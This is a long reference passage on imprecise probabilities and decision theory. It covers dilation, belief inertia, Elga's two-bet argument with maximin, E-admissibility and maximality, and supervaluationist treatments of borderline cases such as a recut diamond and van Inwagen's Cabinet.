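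The overseer has learned that a guard said the sentence, which is more definite than the sentence itself, so it is a mistake to condition on the sentence alone. Suppose guards who find a recut stone say "It is still in the vault" 70 per cent of the time, and that they always answer correctly about untouched and stolen stones. Then the guard says "still in the vault" with probability 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the probability of recutting given that answer is 0.35/0.6, or 7/12. Given the other answer, it is 0.15/0.4, or 3/8. Both precisifications give the same number in each case, so the dilation disappears.

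If the overseer has no idea how guards describe recut stones, the 70 per cent could be anything from 0 to 100, and the range is again 0 to 2/3. But this range now reflects ordinary ignorance about guards, so asking them a few questions would narrow it, whereas no inquiry could narrow the range in the table above.

The set of probabilities for a vague question can also dilate when the evidence is physical, and this dilation is not an error. For example, someone has either recut the stone or filled it with new atoms, with probability 0.5 each, so both precisifications give "still in the vault" a probability of 0.5. Learning that the stone was recut changes the overseer's answer to "form 0, material 1", and learning that it has new atoms changes the answer to "form 1, material 0". Without the labels, {0.5} becomes {0, 1} whatever the inspection finds.

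White's first objection does not apply here, because the evidence shows what happened to the stone and so is plainly relevant. The objection from Reflection does not apply either. Topey asked why it should matter which member gives which number, and here the labels supply the reason. An owner who wants to sell the carbon still has all of it if the answer is "form 0, material 1" and has lost it if the answer is "form 1, material 0", so the owner would be foolish to refuse a free inspection. The overseer already knew that the diamond was a borderline case, since both possibilities were, and now learns which borderline case it is.

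This is an instance of a general rule. For each precisification, the probability of "yes" before an inspection is the average of its possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely the findings are. Because the findings are physical, all the precisifications use the same weights. Now, the highest of several averages cannot exceed the average of the highest values, and the lowest cannot be less than the average of the lowest values. It follows that

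width before the inspection ≤ average width after it.

Physical evidence can therefore widen the range for a vague question, but it cannot narrow the range on average. If the inspection reveals the complete physical state, the range afterwards has width 1 for a borderline case and width 0 for any other, so the average width equals the probability of a borderline case. In the stone example, the probabilities are 0.4 for untouched, 0.3 for recut and 0.3 for new atoms. The width is 0 before the inspection and 0.6 on average after it.

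By contrast, the two security consultants who gave 0.6 and 0.9 for an ordinary theft agreed about the meaning of "the diamond" but disagreed about how likely a guard was to find it missing, so they did not share the weights. Once the guard had looked, they would both say 1 or both say 0. So if an inspection would narrow a range whatever the result, some of the width must come from doubt or disagreement about the facts.

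### Ranges that evidence does not move

Evidence seems to have too much effect in cases of dilation, but in other cases it seems to have none, which philosophers call belief inertia. In Rinard's urn example, the range for "All are green" stays at [0, 1] however many green marbles are drawn.

The reason is easy to see in terms of odds. A green marble is ten times as likely if all the marbles are green as if only one-tenth are, so each green draw multiplies a member's odds on the all-green hypothesis by 10. Ten green draws multiply them by ten billion. A member that began with odds of 1 to ten billion has now reached even odds, and one that began with odds of 1 to a trillion has reached only 1 to 100. For any odds we name, some member began at one ten-billionth of them and has now reached them.

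Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, mention that Bayesians often answer the charge of subjectivity by pointing out that different starting opinions "wash out" as evidence accumulates. In this example, each member strictly between 0 and 1 eventually converges to the truth. But there is never a time when all of them are close to it, and the range depends only on the slowest members. If the members had started between 0.01 and 0.99, ten green marbles would have put them all above 0.9999999.

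This did not trouble Peter Walley, who regarded [0, 1] as a trivial model of complete ignorance that one should not expect to be useful in practice. He noted that sets only slightly narrower allow one to learn well from evidence. The encyclopedia describes another remedy, which is to discard members that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. A member that assigned probability 1 to only one-tenth of the marbles being green would be a good candidate, because it gave ten green draws in a row a probability of one in ten billion. Both remedies need a cut-off that the evidence does not supply.

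In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that the problem is far more widespread than such examples suggest. Joyce holds that a credal set should contain exactly the functions compatible with a person's evidence, and he is willing to accept inertia for a coin of unknown bias. But his rule also applies to someone who has learned nothing yet. Only very weak constraints would limit that person's set, so almost all of their beliefs would start wide and stay wide.

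Everyday judgements look different. Vallinder's friend Jakob loves spicy food, and they have eaten phaal, a very hot curry, together a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that Jakob will have phaal tonight seems clearly too low, and 0.9 clearly too high. But it is hard to identify any fact about objective chances that excludes these numbers. To exclude them, defenders of credal sets may have to allow some personal choice in where a set begins. Vallinder thinks this is the best response, but it weakens the complaint that people with single probability functions choose numbers their evidence does not support.

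The set {0, 1} for a recut diamond stays fixed as evidence comes in, which is harmless. This can happen in the same case as belief inertia, and labels distinguish the two. Suppose a system has ruled out theft and replacement of the stone's atoms, but has no evidence about whether anyone has recut it, so it gives recutting the probability range [0, 1]. Its answer to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" is then "form anywhere from 0 to 1, material 1". A microphone then picks up a noise that is five times as likely if someone has used a grinding wheel. Belief inertia keeps the form range at 0 to 1 even though the noise is good evidence of recutting, and this is a defect.

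Then a guard looks and finds a square stone. This conclusive evidence overcomes the inertia, because every member that gave recutting some probability now gives it 1, and the one that had ruled it out drops out of the set. The answer becomes "form 0, material 1" and should stay that way. An overseer who received only the lower and upper probabilities would have seen 0 and 1 before the noise, after it, and after the guard's visit.

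## Two bets on one event: choosing with a set of probabilities

With a single probability function, the standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. A set of functions has no equally obvious rule, because different functions in the set can give different actions the highest expected value. The cautious rule that led Mark to pay for a covered coin is only one possibility. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for sets is acceptable and concludes that a perfectly rational person would always have exact credences.

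Elga's objection to sets of probabilities concerns what a person who has one should do, though he admits that sets are tempting. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? A range, such as 10 to 80 per cent, is a natural answer.

### Elga's two bets

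Let *H* be some claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other.

- Bet A: you lose $10 if *H* is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if *H* is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, you learn nothing about *H* between them, and you care only about money and value each dollar equally. If you accept both bets, you win one and lose the other, so you gain $5 whether or not it rains. You need not accept both, since someone almost certain of rain would do better to take B alone. But Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one, because refusing both is certain to leave you $5 worse off than accepting both.

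People with exact credences always satisfy this premise. If your credence in *H* is *x*, bet A has an expected value of 15(1 − *x*) − 10*x* = 15 − 25*x*, and bet B has an expected value of 25*x* − 10. The first is positive if *x* is below 0.6 and the second if *x* is above 0.4, so at least one bet always has a positive expected value.

Suppose your credal set gives *H* every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value then runs from −5 to 12.5 for A and from −7.5 to 10 for B. Each bet has a positive expected value on some of these probabilities and a negative one on others, so each seems optional. But if you may refuse A and you may refuse B, it seems that you may refuse both.

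Elga considers several ways to avoid this. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 0.45, so that a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste is worth exactly $45 to you. But if the evidence is too unspecific to support an exact credence, it is hard to see how it could support an exact price.

Another proposal is that acting narrows the set of probabilities. If you refuse A, you drop the probabilities on which A was worth accepting, which leaves a range from 0.6 to 0.8 and makes B attractive. Elga objects that someone who puts on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

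You could also leave your credences alone and refuse A only if you plan to accept B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. On one day she refuses A and is then offered B, and on another day she is offered only B. Accepting B has the same consequences on both days, so Elga thinks rationality cannot require it on the first day and leave it optional on the second. If Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, a bare rule against doing so seems to him no better than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but refusing both bets is not. Defenders of "resolute choice" disagree, because people who keep to their plans sometimes do better by their own standards than people who reconsider at every step.

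### Four decision rules

Elga's argument works by elimination, so it is only as good as his list of rules. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, compares several rules that statisticians and economists have proposed. Four of them are important here. (Expected utility is expected value, with outcomes measured by how much the person cares about them, which here means dollars.)

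- **Maximin expected utility:** find the lowest expected utility that any member of the set gives to each action, and choose an action for which this number is highest.
- **E-admissibility:** an action is permissible if at least one member gives it an expected utility as high as that of every alternative.
- **Maximality:** an action is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected utility under every member.
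- **Interval dominance:** an action is permissible unless the lowest expected utility of some alternative is higher than the action's own highest.

Maximality permits everything that maximin or E-admissibility permits, and interval dominance permits everything that maximality does. E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose you can choose one of three things: 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, or a ticket that pays a dollar if it lands tails. Whatever the probability of heads, one of the tickets is worth at least 50 cents, so the cash is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits the cash, because neither ticket beats it under every probability in the set.

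Interval dominance, which also appears in an experiment with a language model, can permit an action that is worse than another in every state of the world. In Chandler's example, one action has utility 2 in one state and 4 in another, while a second action has utilities 1 and 3 in those states. If one member of the set gives probability 1 to the first state and another gives probability 1 to the second, the second action's highest expected utility, 3, is greater than the first action's lowest, 2, so interval dominance permits both.

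The effect of the rules on Elga's bets depends on how you apply the rules. You could judge each bet as if the other did not exist. You could decide on one bet at a time, taking into account what you will do next. Or you could choose one of four plans at the start: accept both bets (worth 5 under every member of the set), A alone (−5 to 12.5), B alone (−7.5 to 10) or neither (0).

| Rule | Each bet on its own | Bet by bet, with foresight | One choice among four plans |
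|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Must refuse both | Must accept both | Must accept both |
| E-admissibility | May refuse both | May refuse both | Must accept at least one |
| Maximality | May refuse both | May refuse both | Must accept at least one |
| Interval dominance | May refuse both | May refuse both | Must accept at least one |

In the last column, even the most permissive rule excludes refusing both bets, because the lowest expected utility of accepting both is 5 and the highest expected utility of refusing both is 0. So someone with a set of probabilities can still see that refusing both is a bad plan. The difficulty arises because Elga's bettor never chooses a plan, and, as Chandler points out, rationality does not require the ability to bind oneself to future actions.

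### The reply from foresight

Under maximin, foresight is enough to make you accept both bets. If you have accepted A, you will also accept B, because the two together guarantee 5, while A alone could be worth as little as −5. If you have refused A, you will also refuse B, because B alone could be worth as little as −7.5, while refusing both leaves you with 0. You can work this out before the first offer, so you accept A, knowing that accepting it leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0.

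Sahlin and Weirich defended maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Chandler did so independently. Elga accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that maximin escapes his argument, and added that Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed him on closely related points in a long email correspondence. He also reported Sarah Moss's finding that someone who bets by midpoints can behave unlike anyone with exact credences, which makes the midpoint rule even worse than he had thought.

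Chandler proves that the reply works for every range if you know your own credences, know they will not change and are certain that you will choose rationally later. If the lowest probability of *H* is above 0.4, B has positive expected utility under every member of the set, so you will accept it even if you have refused A. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, the lowest expected utility of refusing A is at most 0, while that of accepting A is at least 5, because you can still take B.

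The other three rules fail even with these assumptions. After refusing A, you may accept or refuse B, so you can't predict your choice just from knowing that you will be rational. Suppose you think you are as likely as not to accept B, whatever you do about A. For the member that gives *H* a probability of 0.8, refusing A is worth 5, which is half of the 10 that B is worth. Accepting A is worth 0, the average of 5 if you also accept B and −5 if you don't. All three rules therefore let you refuse A and then refuse B.

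In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) argues against every reply that appeals to foresight. She claims that anyone with imprecise credences will bet unstably, so they cannot rely on predictions of their own later choices. Her claim seems plausible for a person with only a rough sense of how likely rain is. It is less clear that it applies to a person or computer program that calculates each choice from a fixed set of probabilities by a known rule.

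But maximin has other problems. It sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as we saw with Mark's covered coin and as Elga notes in his correction. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, thinks a deeper problem is that maximin ranks every pair of options. Many people use credal sets so that they can suspend judgement about which option is better, and maximin never lets them.

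### Whether refusing both is irrational

Elga says he has no further argument for his main premise and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, had already considered a similar case and accepted the opposite conclusion. He thought nobody has to use the same member of the set for two different decisions.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend rules that allow a person to refuse both bets. Bradley later wrote that a good rule must not force people into a sure loss, but it need not forbid every sequence of choices that leads to one. By this standard, maximality is acceptable, but applying maximin to each bet on its own is not.

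They compare the problem with choices between goods that a person cannot rank. For example, someone may have no preference between a piano and a trip to Rome, even with $5 added to the piano. That person could trade a piano and $5 for the trip, and later trade the trip for an identical piano. Each trade seems permissible, but together they cost $5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele point out that if Elga's argument worked, a parallel argument would show that all goods can be ranked, a conclusion that seems too strong.

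The comparison makes it hard to conclude from the two bets that imprecise credences are themselves irrational. It does less to show that refusing both bets is reasonable. The bettor knows from the start that a certain $5 is available, and almost anyone would advise taking it, but the rule merely permits doing so.

Moss compares imprecise credences with moral dilemmas. Someone who cannot weigh a duty to a sick parent against a duty to their patients still has to act, and may do so by identifying with one of the duties. Moss thinks a person with a credal set likewise identifies with one member and acts on it. They may later switch to another member, but this rarely happens in the few seconds between two bets. No member recommends refusing both bets, so someone who stays with one member will accept at least one bet. Rohan Sud reaches a similar result by requiring people to avoid starting sequences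 that no member ranks highest, and Susanna Rinard has a supervaluationist answer that also rules out refusing both.

Bradley objects that these three theories fail on a sequential version of Ellsberg's urn. You choose both bets, and then someone draws a marble for the first, replaces it and draws another for the second. Maximin supports the usual preferences, for red over blue and for "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow", because the lowest probabilities are 1/3 against 0 in the first pair and 2/3 against 1/3 in the second. But a person who acts on one member of the set at a time would have to switch members between the two bets to choose this way consistently, and Moss says people rarely switch.

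This is a serious objection for anyone who adopted credal sets to explain Ellsberg's choices. Bradley suggests that a theory might answer it by requiring people to stay with one member of the set for choices about the same event, but not for choices about different events. Elga's two bets depend on the same event, whereas the two draws from the urn are separate events.

### DiGiovanni's defence of maximality

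The same dispute has continued among effective altruists. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, considers someone judging whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A pause could give safety research time to catch up. It could also come too early to help, or be observed only by careful developers while reckless ones gain ground. After much thought, this person cannot say that lowering the risk is more likely than raising it, less likely, or equally likely.

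DiGiovanni calls such beliefs indeterminate and models them with credal sets. They are indeterminate in Levi's sense, since a pause would either lower the risk or not. He says they differ from a credence of 0.5 in how they respond to slight evidence. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. If the number rose to 40,000, someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 should lean slightly towards the pause. The person in his example might still be unable to say, because every credence in the set would move a little but some would remain above 0.5 and others below it.

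For decisions, DiGiovanni starts from maximality. An obvious objection is that people have to act anyway, and their actions seem to reveal a best guess. He replies that a person can choose for reasons other than total consequences, such as a duty to address a present injustice, and that such a choice reveals no credence about the distant future. He also doesn't think people should average the members of the set, because the weights would be as unsettled as the credences, and the midpoint would depend on how the person happened to set up the estimate.

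One objection is that maximality gives too little guidance. Andreas Mogensen argues that it permits giving to either the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, or the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, because bednets may increase population growth and nobody can weigh up the effects of that on resources, wild animals and technology. Some philosophers consider this conclusion absurd. DiGiovanni answers that maximality still gives clear advice about ordinary aims, since wandering blindly into a road is not the best option under any plausible member of the set. He attributes the lack of guidance about charities to the ambition to count all consequences impartially, and adds that other moral reasons can still decide between them. This defends imprecise credences against the charge of absurdity, but only by giving consequences a much smaller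 role in the decision than most effective altruists want.

A second objection is that under maximality, a single probability at the edge of the set can make an action optional even if all the others favor it. DiGiovanni admits that the edges are vague, so it may be unclear whether a range should begin at 0.45 or 0.42. If an action is better than its alternative whenever the probability is above 0.44, the action is required if the range begins at 0.45 but optional if it begins at 0.42. We could ignore a small margin at each end, but the size of the margin would be just as arbitrary.

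Choosing at random causes a further problem. In the example with the 40 cents, you could toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. If the probability of heads on the unknown coin is *p*, the toss is worth *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2 = 1/2 of a dollar, which is more than 40 cents under every probability in the set. Maximality therefore permits taking the cash only if you cannot randomise or have not thought of it. Elliott Thornley's critique of DiGiovanni's wider argument about the far future concerns such "mixed actions". It won first prize among 76 essays in a competition that Aldred and Tremlett (2026) describe in *Results*. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, decided against awarding a larger prize of up to $50,000.

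### Two judges and a borderline claim

In all these cases *H* has an answer, so Elga's two bets cannot both lose. The following results, about bets on a borderline claim, are original to this reference.

Let *H* be "The diamond is still in the vault", and suppose everyone knows that a jeweller has recut the stone. The owner holds two contracts, each bought for $10. Bet A is with an insurer, who will pay $25 if the diamond is no longer in the vault. Bet B is with an exhibitor, who will pay $25 if it is still there. Each contract has its own judge, who decides whether the diamond is still in the vault.

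| Insurer's judge goes by | Exhibitor's judge goes by | Bet A | Bet B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Form | 15 | −10 | 5 |
| Material | Material | −10 | 15 | 5 |
| Form | Material | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Material | Form | −10 | −10 | −20 |

If both judges use the same precisification, the owner gains $5, just as in Elga's example. If they use different ones, the owner may gain $30 or lose $20, even though neither judge has made a mistake about the stone or about English. In the last row, the insurer refuses to pay because all the carbon is still in the vault, and the exhibitor refuses because the round diamond no longer exists.

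Elga's premise therefore needs the further condition that one precisification settles both bets. Without it, refusing both can be sensible. If the owner has no idea which precisification each judge will use, the set includes a member that gives the last row probability 1. Under that member, refusing both contracts is the best of the four plans. All four rules then permit refusing both, even as a plan made in advance, and maximin requires it.

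The danger is smaller if the stone may not be a borderline case at all. Let *f* be the probability of "still in the vault" by form and *m* the probability by material, where *m* is at least as large as *f*. The worst arrangement for the owner is that the insurer's judge goes by material and the exhibitor's by form. The two contracts together are then worth

(15 − 25*m*) + (25*f* − 10) = 5 − 25(*m* − *f*).

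For the first diamond, with the set {0.6, 0.9}, this is −2.50. The contracts have a negative expected value whenever the range is wider than 0.2. When one precisification settles both contracts, a single number replaces *m* and *f* and cancels out, so the total is always 5.

The same error can occur without any judges if someone adds the contracts' ranges without tracking which precisification gives each value. For the recut stone, each contract is worth −10 or 15. Adding the lowest values and then the highest gives a range from −20 to 30, as if two judges could disagree. But the contracts are worth 15 and −10 by form, and −10 and 15 by material, so the total is 5 either way. The correct method is to add the values within each precisification before comparing precisifications.

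E-admissibility also gives a strange result when a single precisification settles both contracts. The set for the recut stone is {0, 1}. The best plan is to take A alone if the stone is judged by form and B alone if it is judged by material, with a gain of $15 in each case. Accepting both is not the best plan on either precisification, so E-admissibility forbids a certain gain of $5 and makes the owner bet on one side of a question that has no answer. For Elga's range, accepting both was permissible because it was the best plan for members between 0.4 and 0.6. The set {0, 1} has no such members, although its convex hull does. Maximality permits accepting both without them, which is a reason to prefer it to E-admissibility for borderline claims.

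An AI system that answers both the insurer and the exhibitor is like the two judges. If it goes by material for the insurer and by form for the exhibitor, the owner loses $20. The requirement to keep to one precisification across related answers therefore covers every question whose answers someone may combine, including questions in other conversations. Copies of the system that answer different people must share the precisification too.

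Elga's objection about Sally does not apply to this requirement. Sally's refusal of A did not affect what she stood to gain from B, so it was unclear why it should constrain her. The system's first answer does not affect the stone either, but once the insurer has refused to pay because the material is intact, the owner relies on the exhibitor to use the same criterion. Changing the criterion would turn a gain of $5 into a loss of $20.

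Often the system cannot know which answers people will combine. It could then give everyone the labelled answer, "form no, material yes", and leave the insurer and the exhibitor to agree on one label for both contracts and on what that label means. If one required 90 per cent of the carbon to remain and the other only half, both could say "material" and still give different verdicts on a stone that had lost a third of its carbon.

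## A cabinet one may or may not survive: choosing when the outcome is indeterminate

The owner of a recut diamond can avoid many problems by deciding whether to care about its carbon or its cut. This decision is harder when one's own survival is indeterminate. Williams builds a theory of choice around such a case, taken from Peter van Inwagen's *Material Beings* (1990).

A person called Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and someone we call Omega will later walk out. A person survives a pinprick but not a bomb. Presumably, there are disruptions in between that a person neither definitely survives nor definitely fails to survive, and the Cabinet's dials are set to produce one. Even if Alpha knows everything the machine will do to his body and brain, it is still indeterminate whether he is Omega.

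Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment: if he pays about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself, now or later. He would invest if he were certain that he was Omega, and would spend the money on a last party if he were certain that he was not.

Williams assigns numerical values to what Alpha cares about. Alpha's life up to the Cabinet contributes −100, the years after it add 100, riches add 100 and the party adds 10.

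| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

### An unknown outcome and an indeterminate one

Another machine has a 0.5 chance of leaving people unharmed and a 0.5 chance of destroying them and building somebody clearly different. The payoffs are the same, but Alpha can now calculate that investing has an expected utility of 0 and rejecting has −40, so he should invest. He should reject the offer only if the riches are worth less than 20 to him.

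For the Cabinet, Alpha has no such chance to multiply by. His survival has probability 1 if the precisification counts Omega as Alpha and 0 if it does not. Once the riches are worth more than the party, Alpha should invest if he is Omega and should not pay a penny if he is not, however much larger the prize becomes.

Williams asks how Alpha would behave if someone repeated the offer many times, wiping his memory each time. Alpha might always invest, always reject, invest only when the prize passes some threshold, or behave inconstantly, investing on some occasions and rejecting identical offers on others. Williams explores the last pattern. If Alpha always invested, he would be treating borderline survival exactly like survival, and if he always rejected, he would be treating it exactly like death. A threshold would make sense if survival came in degrees or if a hidden fact settled the matter,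 but Williams's supervaluationist theory has no degrees of survival and no hidden fact.

This argument assumes that being the same person is what matters to Alpha. Derek Parfit denied that it should be. If Alpha cared instead about how much of his memory and character Omega would keep, he could weigh that amount directly, much as the owner of the diamond could weigh its carbon. Williams aims to describe a way of thinking that would make inconstancy reasonable, and does not claim to have proved that it is right.

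### Picking a precisification at random

His theory begins with a rule called Caprice, a name he takes from Brian Weatherson. It permits any act that is best on at least one precisification, which amounts to E-admissibility with one probability function per precisification. Alpha may therefore either invest or reject.

Caprice would also allow Alpha to use the same precisification every time. To get the inconstant pattern, Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha should pick at random, with the chance of each act matching the share of precisifications that recommend it. If Omega is Alpha on half of them, Alpha should have an even chance of investing.

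Picking at random is different from tossing a coin. Someone who cannot choose between two equally good cupcakes can just take one. Tossing a coin would be a third option, no better than the other two. In Alpha's case, Caprice forbids tossing a fair coin to decide, even if the broker adds a bonus worth 1 for doing so. With the bonus, the toss is worth 56 if Alpha is Omega, where investing is worth 100, and −94 if he is not, where rejecting is worth −90. The toss is therefore not the best act on either precisification, although it leads to investing and rejecting with the same chances as a random pick.

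### Why an early pick binds later ones

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money if Alpha cancels the contract. The refund would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the first offer | 10 | −90 |
| Invest and keep the contract | 100 | −100 |
| Invest and then cancel | 5 | −95 |

Investing and then cancelling leaves him 5 worse off than rejecting the first offer, whether or not Alpha is Omega. But if he makes each choice independently, with even chances, he will invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

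Williams prevents this with what he calls a score, a list of the precisifications not yet ruled out. Each act removes those on which it was not permissible. Investing is right only if Alpha is Omega, so on every precisification that remains after the agent invests, Omega is Alpha and the agent should keep the contract. At the start, each act has the same chance of being chosen as if the agent had picked one precisification at random and kept to it throughout.

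The score also predicts how people describe colours, if we treat calling a patch "red" as an act that succeeds when the patch is red. Suppose 99 borderline patches run from red towards orange, and the boundary has 100 equally weighted possible places. Someone who sees only patch 91 should call it red 9 per cent of the time, because nine of those places make it red. Someone who starts at the red end and has called the first 90 patches red has already ruled out 90 places. Nine of the remaining ten make patch 91 red, so this person should call it red 90 per cent of the time.

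This fits the pressure people feel to go on saying "red" when the next patch looks just like the last, but it fits less well with what they do after they switch. Williams acknowledges that people who then look again at the last few patches often relabel them "not red", even though, given the score, they should stick to their earlier answers.

### Bookkeeping and mind-making

Elga found a difficulty in an earlier version of the theory. Suppose Alpha can invest now, reject now, or take a few dollars, worth 1 to him, and decide in five minutes. Waiting seems obviously right, since waiting and then investing is better than investing now, and waiting and then rejecting is better than rejecting now. Yet Caprice forbids waiting, because Alpha knows that he will pick at random later, which gives waiting the same value as the coin toss, 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he is not.

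Williams offers two main solutions, which also give different accounts of what the score is. On the bookkeeping account, each precisification recommends a complete plan for every situation Alpha might face, and an act is permissible if it belongs to a recommended plan that his earlier acts have not ruled out. All these plans begin with waiting, so Alpha should wait. He does not need to work out a whole plan in advance, which no human could do. The score records which plans his acts have ruled out, and his opinion about whether he is Omega never changes. The drawback is that people normally explain an act by what they believe and want at the time, not by how it fits a plan they never made.

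On the mind-making account, Alpha actually forms a belief. It is indeterminate whether he should believe that he is Omega, and when the broker forces him to act, he makes up his mind, knowing he has no grounds for choosing either way. Alpha also assumes that he will act rationally in future. If he is Omega, the rational act after waiting is to invest, so on this precisification the probability that he later invests is 1 and waiting is worth 101. If he is not Omega, the rational act is to reject, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on both precisifications. Once Alpha has invested, he knows what he did and assumes that he acts rationally, which together rule out the precisifications on which investing was a mistake.

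Elga had already objected to a similar proposal for ordinary uncertainty, since putting on a poncho is no evidence of rain. The objection is weaker here, because Alpha is not ignoring any discoverable fact about his survival. But it is still odd that he can become sure of surviving by paying a broker $100. He also has to give later investment a probability of 1 or 0 while knowing that its chance is one half. Williams compares this with someone whose credences may differ from the known chances because they have information about how a chancy process will turn out. But Alpha has no such information, only the assumption that he will be rational.

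Williams is attracted to mind-making but does not want the theory to depend on it. On this account, a permitted act is not determinately rational. It is more like an act the law no longer punishes, whether or not it is still illegal. As with George and Ringo, a critic who takes no side has no basis for calling Alpha irrational.

### Moss's objection

Sarah Moss objects to the theory on behalf of what she calls time-slice epistemology, the view that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your present state of mind. On this view, no basic requirement of rationality links one time to another, but the score seems to be such a requirement.

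Suppose Alpha invested yesterday, and a friend bought an identical contract as a gift for Beta, who is also about to enter the Cabinet. Today both hold the same contract, have the same beliefs and desires, and can cancel for the same refund. On the bookkeeping account, Alpha must keep his contract and Beta may cancel. But Alpha has already spent his $100, and cancelling would now have the same effects for him as for Beta.

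Mind-making gives a partial answer, because Alpha now believes that he will survive and Beta does not, so their present states of mind differ. But Alpha had no grounds for forming this belief, and it is hard to see why he may not drop it just as freely. A rule against changing his mind would be another requirement linking one time to another. A looser alternative is to treat precisifications as Moss treats the members of a credal set. People may occasionally switch between them, but Bradley notes that they may not do so as a strategy. On this view, if Alpha invests and then cancels, he has been unlucky in his changes of mind, but each choice was rational when he made it.

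Moss's objection is convincing as long as nobody else is involved. But if other people have relied on an earlier choice, their reliance is a present fact, so it can matter even on a time-slice theory. That reliance is enough to hold the exhibitor to the insurer's criterion without a special rule about the past.

### Rinard's indeterminate permissions

Susanna Rinard also avoids the need for a score. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) applies supervaluationism to the word "permissible". An act is determinately permissible if every probability function in the set permits it and determinately impermissible if none does. If only some permit it, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Rinard thinks other writers overlooked this view because they assumed that a decision theory must classify every act as either permissible or impermissible.

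In Elga's example, bet A is worth accepting if the probability is below 0.6, and bet B if it is above 0.4.

| Probability of *H* | Refusing A | Refusing B | Refusing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| 0.5 | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| 0.8 | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

On Rinard's theory, it is indeterminate whether you may refuse A and whether you may refuse B, but you determinately may not refuse both. Fine's blob has the same structure, since "pink" and "red" are each indefinite but "pink and red" is false. Elga's argument depends on each refusal being permissible, which Rinard never grants. In the Cabinet case, her theory makes it indeterminate whether Alpha may invest, but determinately impermissible for him to invest and then cancel.

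The theory describes Elga's bets very well but gives little help to the person making them. Suppose you have refused A and the stranger now offers B. You know that refusing B would complete an impermissible sequence, but under the theory it is indeterminate whether you may refuse B considered alone. The theory also rules out the usual choices in the sequential version of Ellsberg's urn, although Karge (2021) modifies the supervaluationist approach to deal with both that problem and Elga's.

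Williams (2017) uses a moral example in *Indeterminate Oughts* to show the need for usable advice. At a party, you told Mary something close to a promise to vote for her. You remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. You now think Fred has much better policies. It may be true that you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to, but you can't work out how to vote from that alone. Rinard's theory would give you no further guidance, whereas mind-making would have you settle on an answer and act on it.

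### Refusing to compromise

Neither theory lets people compromise. Williams imagines a patient who is borderline between life and death. The doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, which is best if the patient is alive, no treatment, which is best if the patient is dead, or a cheap and mediocre treatment. If the doctor simply did not know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could be the sensible choice, because it gives a living patient some chance and wastes less money on a dead one. But if the matter is indeterminate, Williams's theory forbids the cheap treatment, because it is not the best choice on either precisification.

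The following numbers and the comparisons based on them are original to this reference. They include the good that the money could do for other patients.

| | Patient counts as alive | Patient counts as dead |
|---|---|---|
| A: expensive treatment | 10 | 0 |
| B: no treatment | 0 | 10 |
| C: cheap treatment | 6 | 6 |

A doctor with a midpoint credence of 0.5 that the patient is alive would value A and B at 5 and C at 6, and so choose C. Maximin also selects C, because C's lowest value is 6 and the others' is 0. The remaining rules give different answers.

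| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint credence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Maximin | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| E-admissibility over {0, 1} | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| E-admissibility over the convex hull | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Maximality | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Rinard's theory over {0, 1} | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Forbidden |

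C is E-admissible on the hull, because the hull contains the probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 and C is best for all of them. Williams deliberately leaves the hull out because he thinks it would be "utterly ad hoc" to add averages to a set that represents indeterminacy. The earlier reasons for leaving averages out of the labelled set support him. So if the ban on C is wrong, the mistake must be in the rule that an act has to be best on some precisification, not in the choice of set.

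### Whether a guardian should take the compromise

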